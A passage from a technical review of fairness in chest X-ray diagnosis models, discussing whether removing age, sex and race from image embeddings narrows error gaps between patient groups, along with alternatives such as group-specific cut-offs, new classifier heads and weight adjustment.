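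The proof assumes an encoder that learned to make the diagnosis and kept only the information required for it. A general-purpose encoder keeps information about sex whether or not it helps with the diagnosis. The proof therefore applies more directly to encoders trained for one disease than to the frozen encoders that most post-hoc methods correct. This may explain why removing sex barely reduced diagnostic accuracy even though the embeddings encoded it strongly, a result that seems to contradict the proof.

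Jones and colleagues removed attributes during training instead of afterwards, in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The datasets included chest, skin and eye images. When test patients resembled training patients, accuracy fell or stayed about the same in every combination. The largest losses occurred where the attribute was hardest to predict from the image, perhaps because the attribute's features overlapped more with those of the disease. The same problem arises with LEACE in the heart failure example, where the only sign of the attribute is also the sign of the disease.

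In one experiment, the team altered one group's training images so that the disease looked different in that group, then tested the models on unaltered images. Removing the attribute made that group's diagnoses more accurate if the attribute was also easy to predict. Removing an attribute can therefore improve accuracy when its link with the disease exists only in the training data.

### Age as clinical evidence

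Removing age reduces diagnostic accuracy more than removing other demographic attributes, and age is arguably the most medically relevant of them. Enlarged hearts, effusions and edema become more common with age. Suppose an X-ray is completely inconclusive, and 10 percent of younger patients and 40 percent of older patients have the disease. A model with access to the patient's age should estimate the risk at 10 or 40 percent. If the groups are equal in size and the model has no age information, it should estimate 25 percent for everyone, which overstates the risk for the young and understates it for the old.

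There are also good reasons to limit the influence of age. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* points out that a model can give age too much weight compared with direct signs of disease, which is a form of stereotyping, or learn a link with age that does not hold elsewhere. In ChestX-ray14, patients with an effusion were on average only three years older than those without. When the researchers selectively dropped images to widen this difference to 11 years, the average AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.901. The disease itself had not changed, so a hospital without this artificial age difference could not count on the extra accuracy. Some of the AUROC lost by removing age may therefore be accuracy that would not have transferred to other hospitals.

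Another argument for removing age is that the doctor usually knows it already. If the model's probability takes age into account and the doctor then adjusts for it again, age counts twice. A score that reflected only the image would avoid this, but orthogonalisation does not produce one. It gives an older patient with an effusion a lower score than a younger patient with the same amount of fluid. Adding age back as a separate input, as Weber and colleagues suggest, can correct for this in a linear model, but the prediction then uses age explicitly.

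Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that encoding demographic information can have advantages over using recorded categories. A network may learn only the aspects of sex or ethnicity that matter for a disease, and represent them on a continuous scale. This could work better for patients who do not fit the usual categories, such as people of mixed race. They call this a highly idealized view, and it is uncertain whether an encoder learns anything so selective. In later work with Parikh, they recommend keeping the least demographic information that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

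The case for keeping information about race is weaker. The shortcut-testing study treats race as a social construct, so any diagnostic use of it is likely to be a shortcut. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a linear head would lose little accuracy without it. For cardiomegaly in CheXpert, the shortcut-testing study found models that treated Black and White patients more equally and were just as accurate as the original. Reducing the information about age, by contrast, lowered accuracy for effusion.

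## Whether removal narrows the gaps between patient groups

Many researchers want to remove sex, age and race from embeddings because they expect this to make a model's errors more equal across patient groups. Whether it does depends on which errors they count. In one 2026 study, removing race barely changed the difference in AUROC between racial groups. In another, removing sex, race and age together cut the excess of missed disease among young patients by two thirds with one encoder and by a quarter with a second. Both results can be right, because removal can change how many sick patients fall below a cut-off without changing how well the model ranks patients, which is what AUROC measures.

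### Unequal errors and their possible causes

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of the three, applied a single cut-off to all patients, and found that error rates differed between patient groups. Underdiagnosis was often more frequent among patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher underdiagnosis rate than White women. The results for ChestX-ray14 differed from the others, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80, although very few of its patients are that old. The study did not measure how strongly the networks encoded any attribute, so it cannot show that encoding caused the differences.

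In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) make the same objection as Glocker and colleagues, that unequal disease rates alone can produce unequal errors at a shared cut-off. In CheXpert, 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 have the label "No Finding", depending on race, compared with 14 to 21 percent of women under 40.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that such gaps matter whatever their cause. A sick patient whom the model labels healthy may go untreated, and the harm to her is the same even if the gap arose because disease is rare in her group. That is a good reason to close the gap, but removing the encoded attribute may not help if encoding it did not cause the gap.

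### Varying the encoding to see what happens

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examines the cause by experiment. The researchers trained networks with two heads on one encoder, one for a finding and one for the patient's age. During training, each head's errors lead to adjustments in the encoder's weights. The researchers multiplied the age head's adjustments by a number that made the encoder represent age more clearly if positive and less clearly if negative. They trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each, then probed every encoder for age and calculated how steeply the error rates changed with age.

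If encoding causes unequal errors, the networks that encode age most clearly should also have the most unequal errors. For pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14, the rank correlation between the two was weak, at 0.22. It rose to 0.67 in the skewed data described earlier, which had an age difference of 11 years. When the researchers matched the ages, they found no significant correlation.

The amount of age information a network encoded was a poor predictor of fairness across these datasets. Among networks whose age estimates were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by 47 percent per decade of age after training on the skewed data, and by 1.6 percent after training on the matched data. Reducing the encoding of age roughly halved the disparity in networks trained on the skewed data. Matching ages in the training data almost eliminated it, and the average AUROC was as high as with the original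 data (0.883 and 0.882).

The test also detected a link between race and errors for cardiomegaly in CheXpert, with a correlation of 0.47. It found no significant link for acne in a classifier of skin photographs, although the network encoded age clearly and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The network missed acne more often in older people, but varying its encoding of age did not systematically change this gap (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older skin or having less reliable labels, and removing age would correct neither.

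### Removal during training

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* covers many more networks, 3,456 in total, trained on MIMIC-CXR for four labels and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined). It compares false-positive rates for "No Finding" and false-negative rates for effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax across patient groups. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points.

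Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlations the paper highlights range from 0.59, for sex and pneumothorax, to 0.82, for age and "No Finding". These networks differed in settings such as the learning rate, which affects much more than the encoding of age or sex. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of causation than the shortcut test, in which the researchers changed the encoding deliberately.

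The same study tested ways to close these gaps. Without any correction, the false-negative rate for cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains a second head to identify the patient's group and adjusts the encoder to make that head fail, could close this gap while keeping a similar overall AUROC. GroupDRO could do the same, although it is not designed to hide the attribute. It gives more weight during training to the group with the highest loss. Erasure is therefore not the only way to equalise these errors.

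Results at other hospitals were less encouraging. The team tested the MIMIC-CXR networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, to see whether the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere varied widely. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but negative for five combinations and between 0 and 0.5 for three more.

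Moving a model to a new hospital can create a gap between patient groups by worsening its performance more for one group than another. One network trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed men and women at nearly the same rate on images from California. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

The researchers compared eight rules for choosing a network when a developer has data only from the home hospital, using 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at home. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap. The direction of the result is more credible than the p-values, which are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, because the researchers calculated them from 1,000 resamplings of the same 42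 results, and more resamplings would make them smaller still.

More recent work on methods applied during training supports the same conclusion. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a network that learns separate representations of disease and demographics, with a step that reduces the correlation between the two. The gap in error rates across combined demographic groups, averaged over four tasks, was 10.9 percent with this step and 17.7 percent without it. The AUROC was also lower without it.

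All of these methods change the encoder, so a hospital with a frozen encoder cannot use them. There is less evidence for correcting the embeddings afterwards.

### Two results from 2026

Kim and colleagues measured the race gap as the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among White, Black, Asian and other patients. They removed race, two heart conditions (heart failure and atrial fibrillation), or all three from MIMIC-CXR embeddings, and retrained linear heads after each removal. The table gives averages over six encoders.

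| Removed from the embedding | Race gap in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.071 |
| Race | 0.070 |
| Heart failure and atrial fibrillation | 0.079 |
| Race and both heart conditions | 0.079 |

They suggest that the gap widened because the heart conditions carry information about the findings, and losing that information weakens the heads more for some groups than others. The main text gives no confidence intervals for these four figures, which all come from a single split of the patients into training and test sets.

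A second test measured gaps between the sexes and between three age groups (under 50, 50 to 70 and over 70). Removing age and the two heart conditions widened these gaps by 0.0003 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a widening of 0.0016 to a narrowing of 0.0010. The gap shrank in 58 of 120 combinations of encoder, finding and attribute, about as many as expected by chance. The effect varied by finding, with the average gap falling from 0.018 to 0.006 for effusion and rising from 0.031 to 0.038 for atelectasis.

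Askari and Golnari instead measured underdiagnosis, or missed disease. They erased sex, race and age group together from CheXpert embeddings with LEACE and trained MLP heads. For each label, they used a single cut-off for all patients, chosen to maximise Youden's J in separate validation data. The underdiagnosis gap is a group's underdiagnosis rate minus that of the largest group (patients aged 60 to 80 for age, White patients for race).

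| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the gap shrank by 0.113 with BiomedCLIP (95 percent interval 0.073 to 0.153) and by 0.035 with RAD-DINO (0.027 to 0.042). These intervals come from three runs with different random seeds, each of which drew 3,000 test patients from the same pool of 15,000. Because the test sets overlap, the intervals may understate how much the results would vary with new patients. Still, the gap with BiomedCLIP shrank in all three runs, and the change is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

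The evidence on race is much weaker. The interval for the change with BiomedCLIP includes zero, and Askari and Golnari claim only to show the direction of the change. CheXpert has so few Black patients that each test set probably includes only about 150. The gaps for women and for Asian patients were close to zero before and after erasure.

Patients over 80 fared worse after erasure relative to patients aged 60 to 80. With BiomedCLIP, their underdiagnosis rate was 0.027 lower than the younger group's before erasure and 0.035 higher afterwards.

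### Moving scores past a cut-off

The two studies' results can differ because they measure different things. For an attribute with two categories, orthogonalisation subtracts the same vector from the embedding of every patient in a group. If a linear head's weights stay fixed, this shifts all of the group's scores by the same amount. The patients keep their order, so the group's AUROC cannot change, but their scores move relative to the cut-off.

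In a version of the earlier made-up example with older and younger patients instead of men and women, 40 percent of the older patients and 10 percent of the younger ones are sick. The signs of disease again average 1.5 in the sick and 0 in the healthy. The head adds 0.8 to the score of every older patient and flags anyone who scores above 1.

| Subtracted from every older patient's score | Sick and missed, younger | Sick and missed, older | Healthy but flagged, younger | Healthy but flagged, older |
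|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 31% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.25 | 31% | 48% | 16% | 7% |

The AUROC is 0.856 for both groups in every row, so a study that compared only AUROCs would report no gap and no effect. Before the subtraction, the head misses sick younger patients at three times the rate of sick older ones at the cut-off. Subtracting 0.80 cancels the amount the head added to the score for older age. This closes the gap, but only because the head now misses more disease in older patients; it finds no more cases in younger ones. The hospital could then lower the cut-off to miss fewer sick patients in both groups, but this would cause more false alarms.

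Orthogonalisation would subtract 1.25, the whole difference between the groups' average scores. The additional 0.45 is the same overcorrection as in the earlier example, and it disadvantages the older group. The same may have happened to the oldest patients in the CheXpert experiment. LEACE and an MLP head do not subtract exactly the same amount for everyone in a group, so the example matches that experiment only approximately.

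The race result of Kim and colleagues follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Retraining the heads could have changed how patients ranked within a group, but removing race barely affected accuracy, so the new heads probably ranked patients much as the old ones had. Removing heart failure, by contrast, lowers the scores of some patients relative to others of the same race, so it can change a racial group's AUROC and therefore the gap between groups. Similarly, Weber and colleagues removed age and sex along with race, which may explain why some of their racial differences in AUROC shrank.

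Before removal, the gaps in Kim and colleagues' data were also larger at the cut-off than in the AUROC. False-positive rates differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between age groups and between racial groups, while the AUROC differed by 0.05 to 0.07. Kim and colleagues do not report how removal changed the false-positive gaps, and Askari and Golnari do not report the AUROC for each group. Comparing both measures before and after the same correction would show whether the cut-off accounts for the disagreement.

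Part of the race gap in AUROC may be noise, which no correction could remove. Averaged over findings and encoders, the AUROC was nearly the same in all four groups, between 0.752 and 0.767. The gap for a typical finding is nevertheless 0.07, because the groups with the highest and lowest AUROC vary across findings and encoders. If four groups had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the highest and lowest estimates would still differ by about 0.06 on average. Kim and colleagues mention uncertainty in the smaller groups as one source of the gap. However, they go too far in ruling out a reduction in the race gap of more than about 3 percent from removal, because they derive that limit from the test on sex and age, and some race groups are much smaller.

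### Other differences between the two studies

The choice of measure is not the only thing that separates the experiments.

| | Kim and colleagues | Askari and Golnari |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | MIMIC-CXR, Boston | CheXpert, Stanford |
| Labels | Ten findings, without "No Finding" | "No Finding" |
| Blank labels | Discarded | Counted as negative |
| Attributes removed | Race, heart conditions, or age with heart conditions | Sex, race and age group together |
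| Correction | Regression on recorded attributes | LEACE |
| Head | Linear | MLP with 512 hidden units |
| Gap | Highest minus lowest AUROC | Difference in underdiagnosis from the largest group |

The choice of label may affect the result as much as the choice of measure. Age is a strong predictor of "No Finding", and removing age makes a classifier head less likely to label young patients healthy. Removal has little to change when a finding is about equally common in both groups. Kim and colleagues left out "No Finding", the label that should change most.

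The choice of encoder alone cannot explain the disagreement, since both studies used BiomedCLIP. It may explain why erasure had less effect with RAD-DINO. LEACE left more nonlinear age information in RAD-DINO's embeddings than in BiomedCLIP's, and an MLP head could still use that information. With only two encoders to compare, other explanations are just as possible.

Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to their test patients' images. A hospital could not do this for future patients, so its results might also be worse. Their second collection, ChestX-ray14, had a different pattern of gaps, and they did not report an erasure experiment on it. The evidence that erasure narrows age gaps after training therefore comes from one hospital.

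Their figures do not show which group, if any, benefited. A gap can shrink because the model finds more disease in young patients or because it misses more in the comparison group. In the made-up example above, only the second happened. A hospital should therefore compare each group's error rates before and after a correction.

The choice between AUROC and error rates also affects how well other corrections appear to work. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a program that removes signs of an attribute from the radiograph itself before diagnosis. The AUROC gap between the sexes fell from 0.031 to 0.026, and the gap between age groups did not change. The paper infers that the risk of poorer care for any group has fallen or at least not risen, but differences in AUROC cannot establish this, because a group's missed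 diagnoses at the cut-off could still have increased.

### Why hiding an attribute does not guarantee fairness

Petersen and colleagues argue that removing even the leftover information that nonlinear probes find would not close the gaps between patient groups. They distinguish two versions of complete removal, which they call marginal and class-conditional invariance.

The marginal version of removal gives the embedding the same distribution in every group. A classifier head with a single cut-off must then flag the same share of each group, which causes errors when disease rates differ. Their extreme example is breast cancer, which is much rarer in men, so a model that flagged equal shares of men and women would be absurd.

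Parikh and colleagues found that hiding the attribute almost completely widened the difference in error rates between groups in two datasets. In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the difference rose from 0.28 to 0.40, and in Dutch it rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Neither dataset is medical, but the mechanism requires only that the outcome is more common in one group.

The class-conditional version requires equal distributions only among people with the same diagnosis. It allows disease rates to differ between groups and makes error rates equal, which is why He and colleagues fitted LEACE separately to sick and healthy patients. But when disease rates differ, equal error rates worsen calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the actual frequency of disease. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy in each of two groups. If 40 percent of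 the first group are sick, 73 percent of its flagged patients have the disease. If 10 percent of the second group are sick, only 31 percent of its flagged patients do. A doctor who reads a flag as the same level of risk in both groups will overtreat one or undertreat the other.

The same conflict occurs in real networks. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, networks that underdiagnosed age groups more equally tended to be less equally calibrated, with a correlation of −0.85. In the income data of Parikh and colleagues, class-conditional removal lowered the difference in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.08, but raised the difference in the share of positive predictions that were correct from 0.18 to 0.40.

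Differences in severity create a further problem. Suppose that most young patients with pneumonia have a mild case and most old patients a severe one. If sick patients must have the same distribution of embeddings at every age, the encoder has to give some mild cases in the young the same embedding as severe cases in the old. Petersen and colleagues point out that this is itself unequal treatment, hidden inside the encoder. A similar problem arises when one group's images are harder to read, for instance because breast tissue obscures the lungs. The model should be less confident about these images, but equal distributions would prevent that.

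Equality between groups in one set of patients may also not hold in another. If a disease becomes more common in one group, the mix of sick and healthy embeddings in that group changes, and marginal invariance no longer holds even though the encoder is the same. Parikh and colleagues show that class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change as long as the disease looks the same as before. It does not hold if the severity of the disease changes.

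Finally, errors in the labels can hide a real gap between patient groups or create a false one. If 100 women have a disease and doctors record 20 of them as "No Finding", a head that misses the same 20 matches every label, so its measured underdiagnosis rate is zero. A better head that detects all 100 appears to overdiagnose 20 healthy women. Bernhardt and colleagues raise this objection to the 2021 underdiagnosis study, whose test labels come from the same reports as its training labels. They consider new labels from experts the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one.

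### The case for reducing encoding anyway

The best reply accepts these points but questions the test setting. Jones and colleagues note that when training and test patients come from the same hospital, any bias in the training data is also in the test data, so a model that exploits the bias scores well and a correction that removes it looks harmful. Their proof that removal cannot be both effective and harmless applies only when the two sets of patients are alike. A hospital usually wants a model that works for future patients, for whom an accidental link between an attribute and a disease may no longer hold.

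The difference between men and women in breast cancer is real and will be there at any hospital, so breast cancer is a poor guide to cases where a link between patient group and disease holds only at some hospitals. For example, if one hospital X-rays its Black patients mainly on one machine, for reasons unrelated to their health, a model may learn a link between race and disease that fails elsewhere. The cardiomegaly result from shortcut testing and DANN's advantage at new hospitals are what we would expect if some links are of this kind.

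Petersen and colleagues concede part of this. They object to strict invariance, but say that a milder penalty, which only discourages a network from encoding an attribute more strongly than the task requires, may help. They also think invariant embeddings might work better for groups absent from the training data, though they say benchmark results so far seem to contradict this. For groups on which a model performs poorly, they recommend balancing the data, collecting more of it and checking the labels.

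The reply is stronger for training methods than for corrections to a frozen embedding, because DANN shapes what the encoder learns about disease, whereas LEACE can only remove information already in the embedding. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Askari and Golnari trained a corrected head at one hospital and tested it at another, so it is unknown whether linear removal would share DANN's advantage on new patients. The experiment would take little computation, because both studies worked with stored embeddings.

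## Post-hoc corrections that do not erase the attribute

Erasing an attribute changes a model's errors only indirectly, and sometimes hardly at all. Other post-hoc corrections leave the attribute in the embedding and act on the errors directly. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each patient group, train a different kind of head, or adjust the trained network's weights. With a vision-language encoder, it can also use text instead of patient records to find a direction to remove, though this is closer to erasure.

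### A separate cut-off for each group

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found race differences in false-positive rate within hospitals, but none of its 117 chest X-ray models had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC. The differences in false-positive rate therefore appear at the cut-off, although the test could have missed a small difference in AUROC. Still, the paper sensibly suggests that hospitals examine the cut-off for each group before they retrain a model.

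If one group's scores are only shifted by a constant, separate cut-offs can equalise both kinds of error. In the earlier example, the head added 0.8 to every older patient's score, so raising the cut-off for older patients by 0.8 closes both gaps.

Separate cut-offs work less well when the model ranks patients in one group less accurately. In another earlier example, half the women and half the men are sick, and the women's images are noisier, so the signs of disease have a standard deviation of 2 among women and 1 among men. In the table, the men's cut-off stays at 1 and the women's varies.

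| Women's cut-off | Sick men missed | Sick women missed | Healthy men flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 16% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 60% | 16% | 16% |

A cut-off of 0.5 equalises missed disease but widens the gap in false alarms from 15 to 24 percentage points. A cut-off of 2 equalises false alarms, but the head then misses most of the sick women. The hospital must decide which error matters more and know each patient's sex to apply the right cut-off.

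Equalised-odds post-processing can equalise both rates by changing some of the model's answers at random. In the example, the hospital could leave the women's cut-off at 1 and replace the head's answer with a coin toss for 46 percent of the men. Both sexes would then have error rates of about 40 and 31 percent. The change would make many men's diagnoses worse without improving any woman's.

The rule for choosing the cut-offs also matters. *FairREAD* (2024), which combines group cut-offs with a method applied during training, picks the cut-off at which a group's true-positive and true-negative rates are closest. In the example, this rule sets the cut-off at 0.75 for both sexes, and the head misses 23 percent of sick men and 35 percent of sick women. The rule balances the two error rates within each group but does not equalize them between groups.

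Cut-offs matter especially for rare findings, because a model may almost never give them a high score. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports that choosing cut-offs with rare findings in mind reduced the share of missed cases in MIMIC-CXR from 87 to 74 percent. The share missed in the worst-off group also fell, whether groups were defined by sex, age, race or insurance. But lower cut-offs always find more cases, so a hospital would have to weigh this gain against the extra false alarms.

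Any such cut-off is imprecise for a small group. If a group has only 20 sick patients in the data, an estimated miss rate of 31 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Recalibration by group

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities so that they match how often the disease actually occurs. To do this separately for each group g, a hospital can fit a small logistic regression to that group's scores s:

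p = σ(α_g + β_g·s).

As long as β_g is positive, the AUROC within each group stays the same. Applying one probability cut-off to everyone then has the same effect as applying a different score cut-off to each group.

These cut-offs usually do not equalise errors. Suppose again that 40 percent of older patients and 10 percent of younger ones are sick, and that the score reflects only the signs of disease. With a shared cut-off on this score, the head misses the same share of sick patients in both groups. After perfect recalibration, a score of 1 means a risk of 49 percent for an older patient and 14 percent for a younger one. The probabilities are now correct for both groups, but if the hospital flags everyone with a risk above 25 percent, it misses 11 percent of the sick older patients and 49 percent of the sick younger ones.

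*Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested group-specific regressions of this kind on an early-warning system for students. For large groups, the results were almost the same as with one regression for everyone. For groups with fewer than 20 people in the data, the implementation predicted a negative result for every member. In a hospital, this would mean predicting that nobody in a small racial group has the disease.

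### New heads on frozen embeddings

A new head can use the same embedding differently. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced the last layer of a DenseNet-121 with gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They compressed each embedding of 1,024 numbers with PCA, then trained the trees on CheXpert to detect cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema and pleural effusion.

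Mottez and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the share of flagged patients who really have the finding as the cut-off varies. With the original network, the AUPRC differed by 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 between patients above and below 70, and 8.7 between racial groups. They report that the trees narrowed all three gaps and improved overall performance. A new logistic regression head also narrowed the gaps for sex and age, but was less effective for race. The gaps were smallest when the team combined the trees with active learning, which starts with 15,000 labelled images and repeatedly adds those the model is least certain about.

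AUPRC is a poor measure for comparing groups, though, because it depends on how common the finding is. In their data, 18.3 percent of Black patients and 11.5 percent of White patients had cardiomegaly. A head that ranks both groups equally well, with an AUROC of 0.856 as in the earlier examples, would have an AUPRC of about 0.62 for Black patients and 0.51 for White patients. The difference in prevalence alone can therefore produce an 11-point gap. Narrowing that gap could mean that the head has become worse at ranking Black patients.

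The comparison does not isolate the effect of the trees either. The team chose the new head's settings to maximise the AUPRC minus the gaps for sex, age and race, so some of the improvement may come from that choice.

Mottez and colleagues give error rates for one case, pleural effusion in women.

| Share of effusions missed | White women | Asian women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
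| After the correction | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The largest difference fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The paper describes this as a reduction in the subgroups' error rates, but the rate for Asian women rose slightly. It also states that the cut-offs ensured recall above 0.95, which would mean missing fewer than 5 percent of cases. Both statements can be true only if the team set the cut-offs on other patients, for whom the model worked much better.

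The results are less encouraging for general-purpose encoders. In *Lightweight Model Adaptation for Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning Models*, an undated Stanford course report, Mottez also tried new heads on RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight embeddings and found no clear pattern. With MedImageInsight, the race and sex gaps widened on CheXpert. Trees and logistic regression performed about equally well. The published paper omits these experiments. In the course report, trees had no significant advantage over logistic regression even with DenseNet, and the race gap did not shrink on the Boston images.

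A much larger study also found persistent gaps. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a 2025 conference abstract by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, classified 1.3 million radiographs as normal or abnormal using embeddings from RAD-DINO, CheXagent and Google's encoder. It compared gradient-boosted trees with a simpler method that uses two demographically balanced sets of reference embeddings, one normal and one abnormal, and assigns each image to the set it resembles more.

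On frontal images, the trees raised the AUROC from 0.83–0.87 to 0.95–0.97. Age remained the largest source of unequal errors with both methods, and the gap between the best and worst age groups reached almost 30 percentage points. Chavoshi and colleagues do not say which method produced the largest gap, but they describe the gap between age groups as especially wide with the trees.

Changing the labels used to train the head may help more than changing its form. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues compared labels from the CheXpert program with labels that a language model extracted from the same reports. They trained "No Finding" classifiers on 243,331 MIMIC-CXR images. The table shows the difference in underdiagnosis rate between Black and White patients.

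| Model | CheXpert labels | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| Head on RAD-DINO | 0.085 | 0.068 |
| Head on Google's encoder | 0.066 | 0.054 |

The gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 shrank by 35 to 46 percent. Khosravi and colleagues attribute this to more accurate labels. They do not say whether the test labels also changed. If those labels did change, part of the improvement may come from measuring the errors differently, not from better diagnoses.

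### Adjusting the trained weights

A hospital that has access to the network's weights can train it further to reduce a chosen gap. In an early study of this approach for chest X-rays, Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, tried to equalise the share of sick patients detected in two groups. This share jumps whenever a patient's score crosses the cut-off, so it has no useful gradient to guide training. They replaced it with a smooth measure:

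bias = average probability for sick patients in group 0 − average probability for sick patients in group 1.

If the network gives sick women an average probability of 0.6 and sick men 0.7, the bias is −0.1. Their first method, pruning, switches off parts of the network:

1. Calculate how strongly each unit in the network affects the bias.
2. Switch off the units that contribute most to it.
3. Choose the cut-off that gives the best balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates.
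4. Recalculate the effects and repeat.
5. Keep the version with the smallest gap whose balanced accuracy is above a set minimum.

The second method, bias gradient descent, keeps all the units and adjusts their weights in small steps that bring the bias closer to zero. Both methods need the patients' attributes during the correction but not afterwards.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues tested the methods on MIMIC-CXR with two network architectures. They compared men and women on enlargement of the mediastinum, and White and Hispanic patients on pneumonia. The table gives the ResNet-18 results, averaged over 20 splits of the data. The gap is the absolute difference in detection rates between the two groups.

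| Correction | Gap by sex | Balanced accuracy | Gap by ethnicity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Random changes to the weights | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Pruning | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Bias gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Even random changes closed the small gap between the sexes, so the main advantage of gradient descent is that it did so without reducing accuracy. Only equalised-odds post-processing closed the gap between ethnic groups, and it requires every new patient's recorded ethnicity. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that the other methods failed because they had only about 1,000 images for the correction, which was too few, and because ethnicity is harder to detect from an X-ray than sex.

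Their second explanation suggests that this kind of correction uses information that erasure removes. To raise the scores of Hispanic patients in particular, a network that does not receive their ethnicity must respond to features that distinguish them in the image. The correction may therefore work best for attributes that the network encodes strongly, and erasing the attribute first could make it less effective.

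The loss of accuracy can be much larger when the original gap is large. On the Adult income data, pruning reduced the difference in positive predictions between the sexes from 0.32 to 0.04, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with their own, *SWiFT*. It estimates how much each weight contributes to the bias and to the diagnosis, then makes the largest changes to the weights that matter mainly for the bias. It also resets part of the head to zero and retrains it. The team trained and corrected networks on MIMIC-CXR to distinguish pneumothorax from "No Finding", then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The table shows the equalised-odds gap between CheXpert patients above and below 65. This gap reflects differences in both true-positive and false-positive rates.

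| Correction | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Pruning | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Bias gradient descent | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| SWiFT | 0.025 | 0.042 |

The AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in every case. SWiFT halved the gap for ResNet-50, but the improvement for DenseNet-121 was smaller than the variation between training runs. These experiments at least show that a correction made at one hospital can narrow a gap at another. The studies of linear removal did not test this.

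A hospital that reaches its encoder only through an interface could still apply bias gradient descent to an MLP head of its own.

### Directions defined by words

A vision-language encoder places images and sentences in the same space, so words can define the direction to remove. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, describe how to build one. For the direction "male", they compute embeddings for several phrases such as "a photo of a man", subtract the embeddings of neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person", and average the differences. If the columns of a matrix A contain the directions for all the groups, the corrected embedding is

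v′ = v − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.

The formula resembles orthogonalisation, but A contains directions in the embedding space, not patients' attributes. The method therefore needs no patient records.

Some methods correct only the embeddings of the sentences that the model compares with each image. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) found that projecting the attribute out of these embeddings did not improve performance by itself. It therefore added a calibration step based on pairs of sentences that should mean the same once the attribute is removed. The image embeddings do not change, so a probe could still predict the attribute from them.

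Removing one concept can also strengthen the association with another, because projection shortens an embedding and these models compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which divides by their lengths. Suppose an embedding has components of 3 for sex, 2 for age and 6 for disease, all at right angles. Its length is 7, and its similarity to the age direction is 2/7, or 0.29. Removing sex reduces the length to 6.32 and raises the similarity to age to 0.32. Gerych and colleagues prove that the similarity to every direction at right angles to the removed ones grows by the same factor, here 1.11. Age therefore makes up a larger share of the embedding but does not gain relative to disease, whose similarity also rises, from 0.86 to 0.95. If the directions for sex and age overlap, the bias for age can rise or fall.

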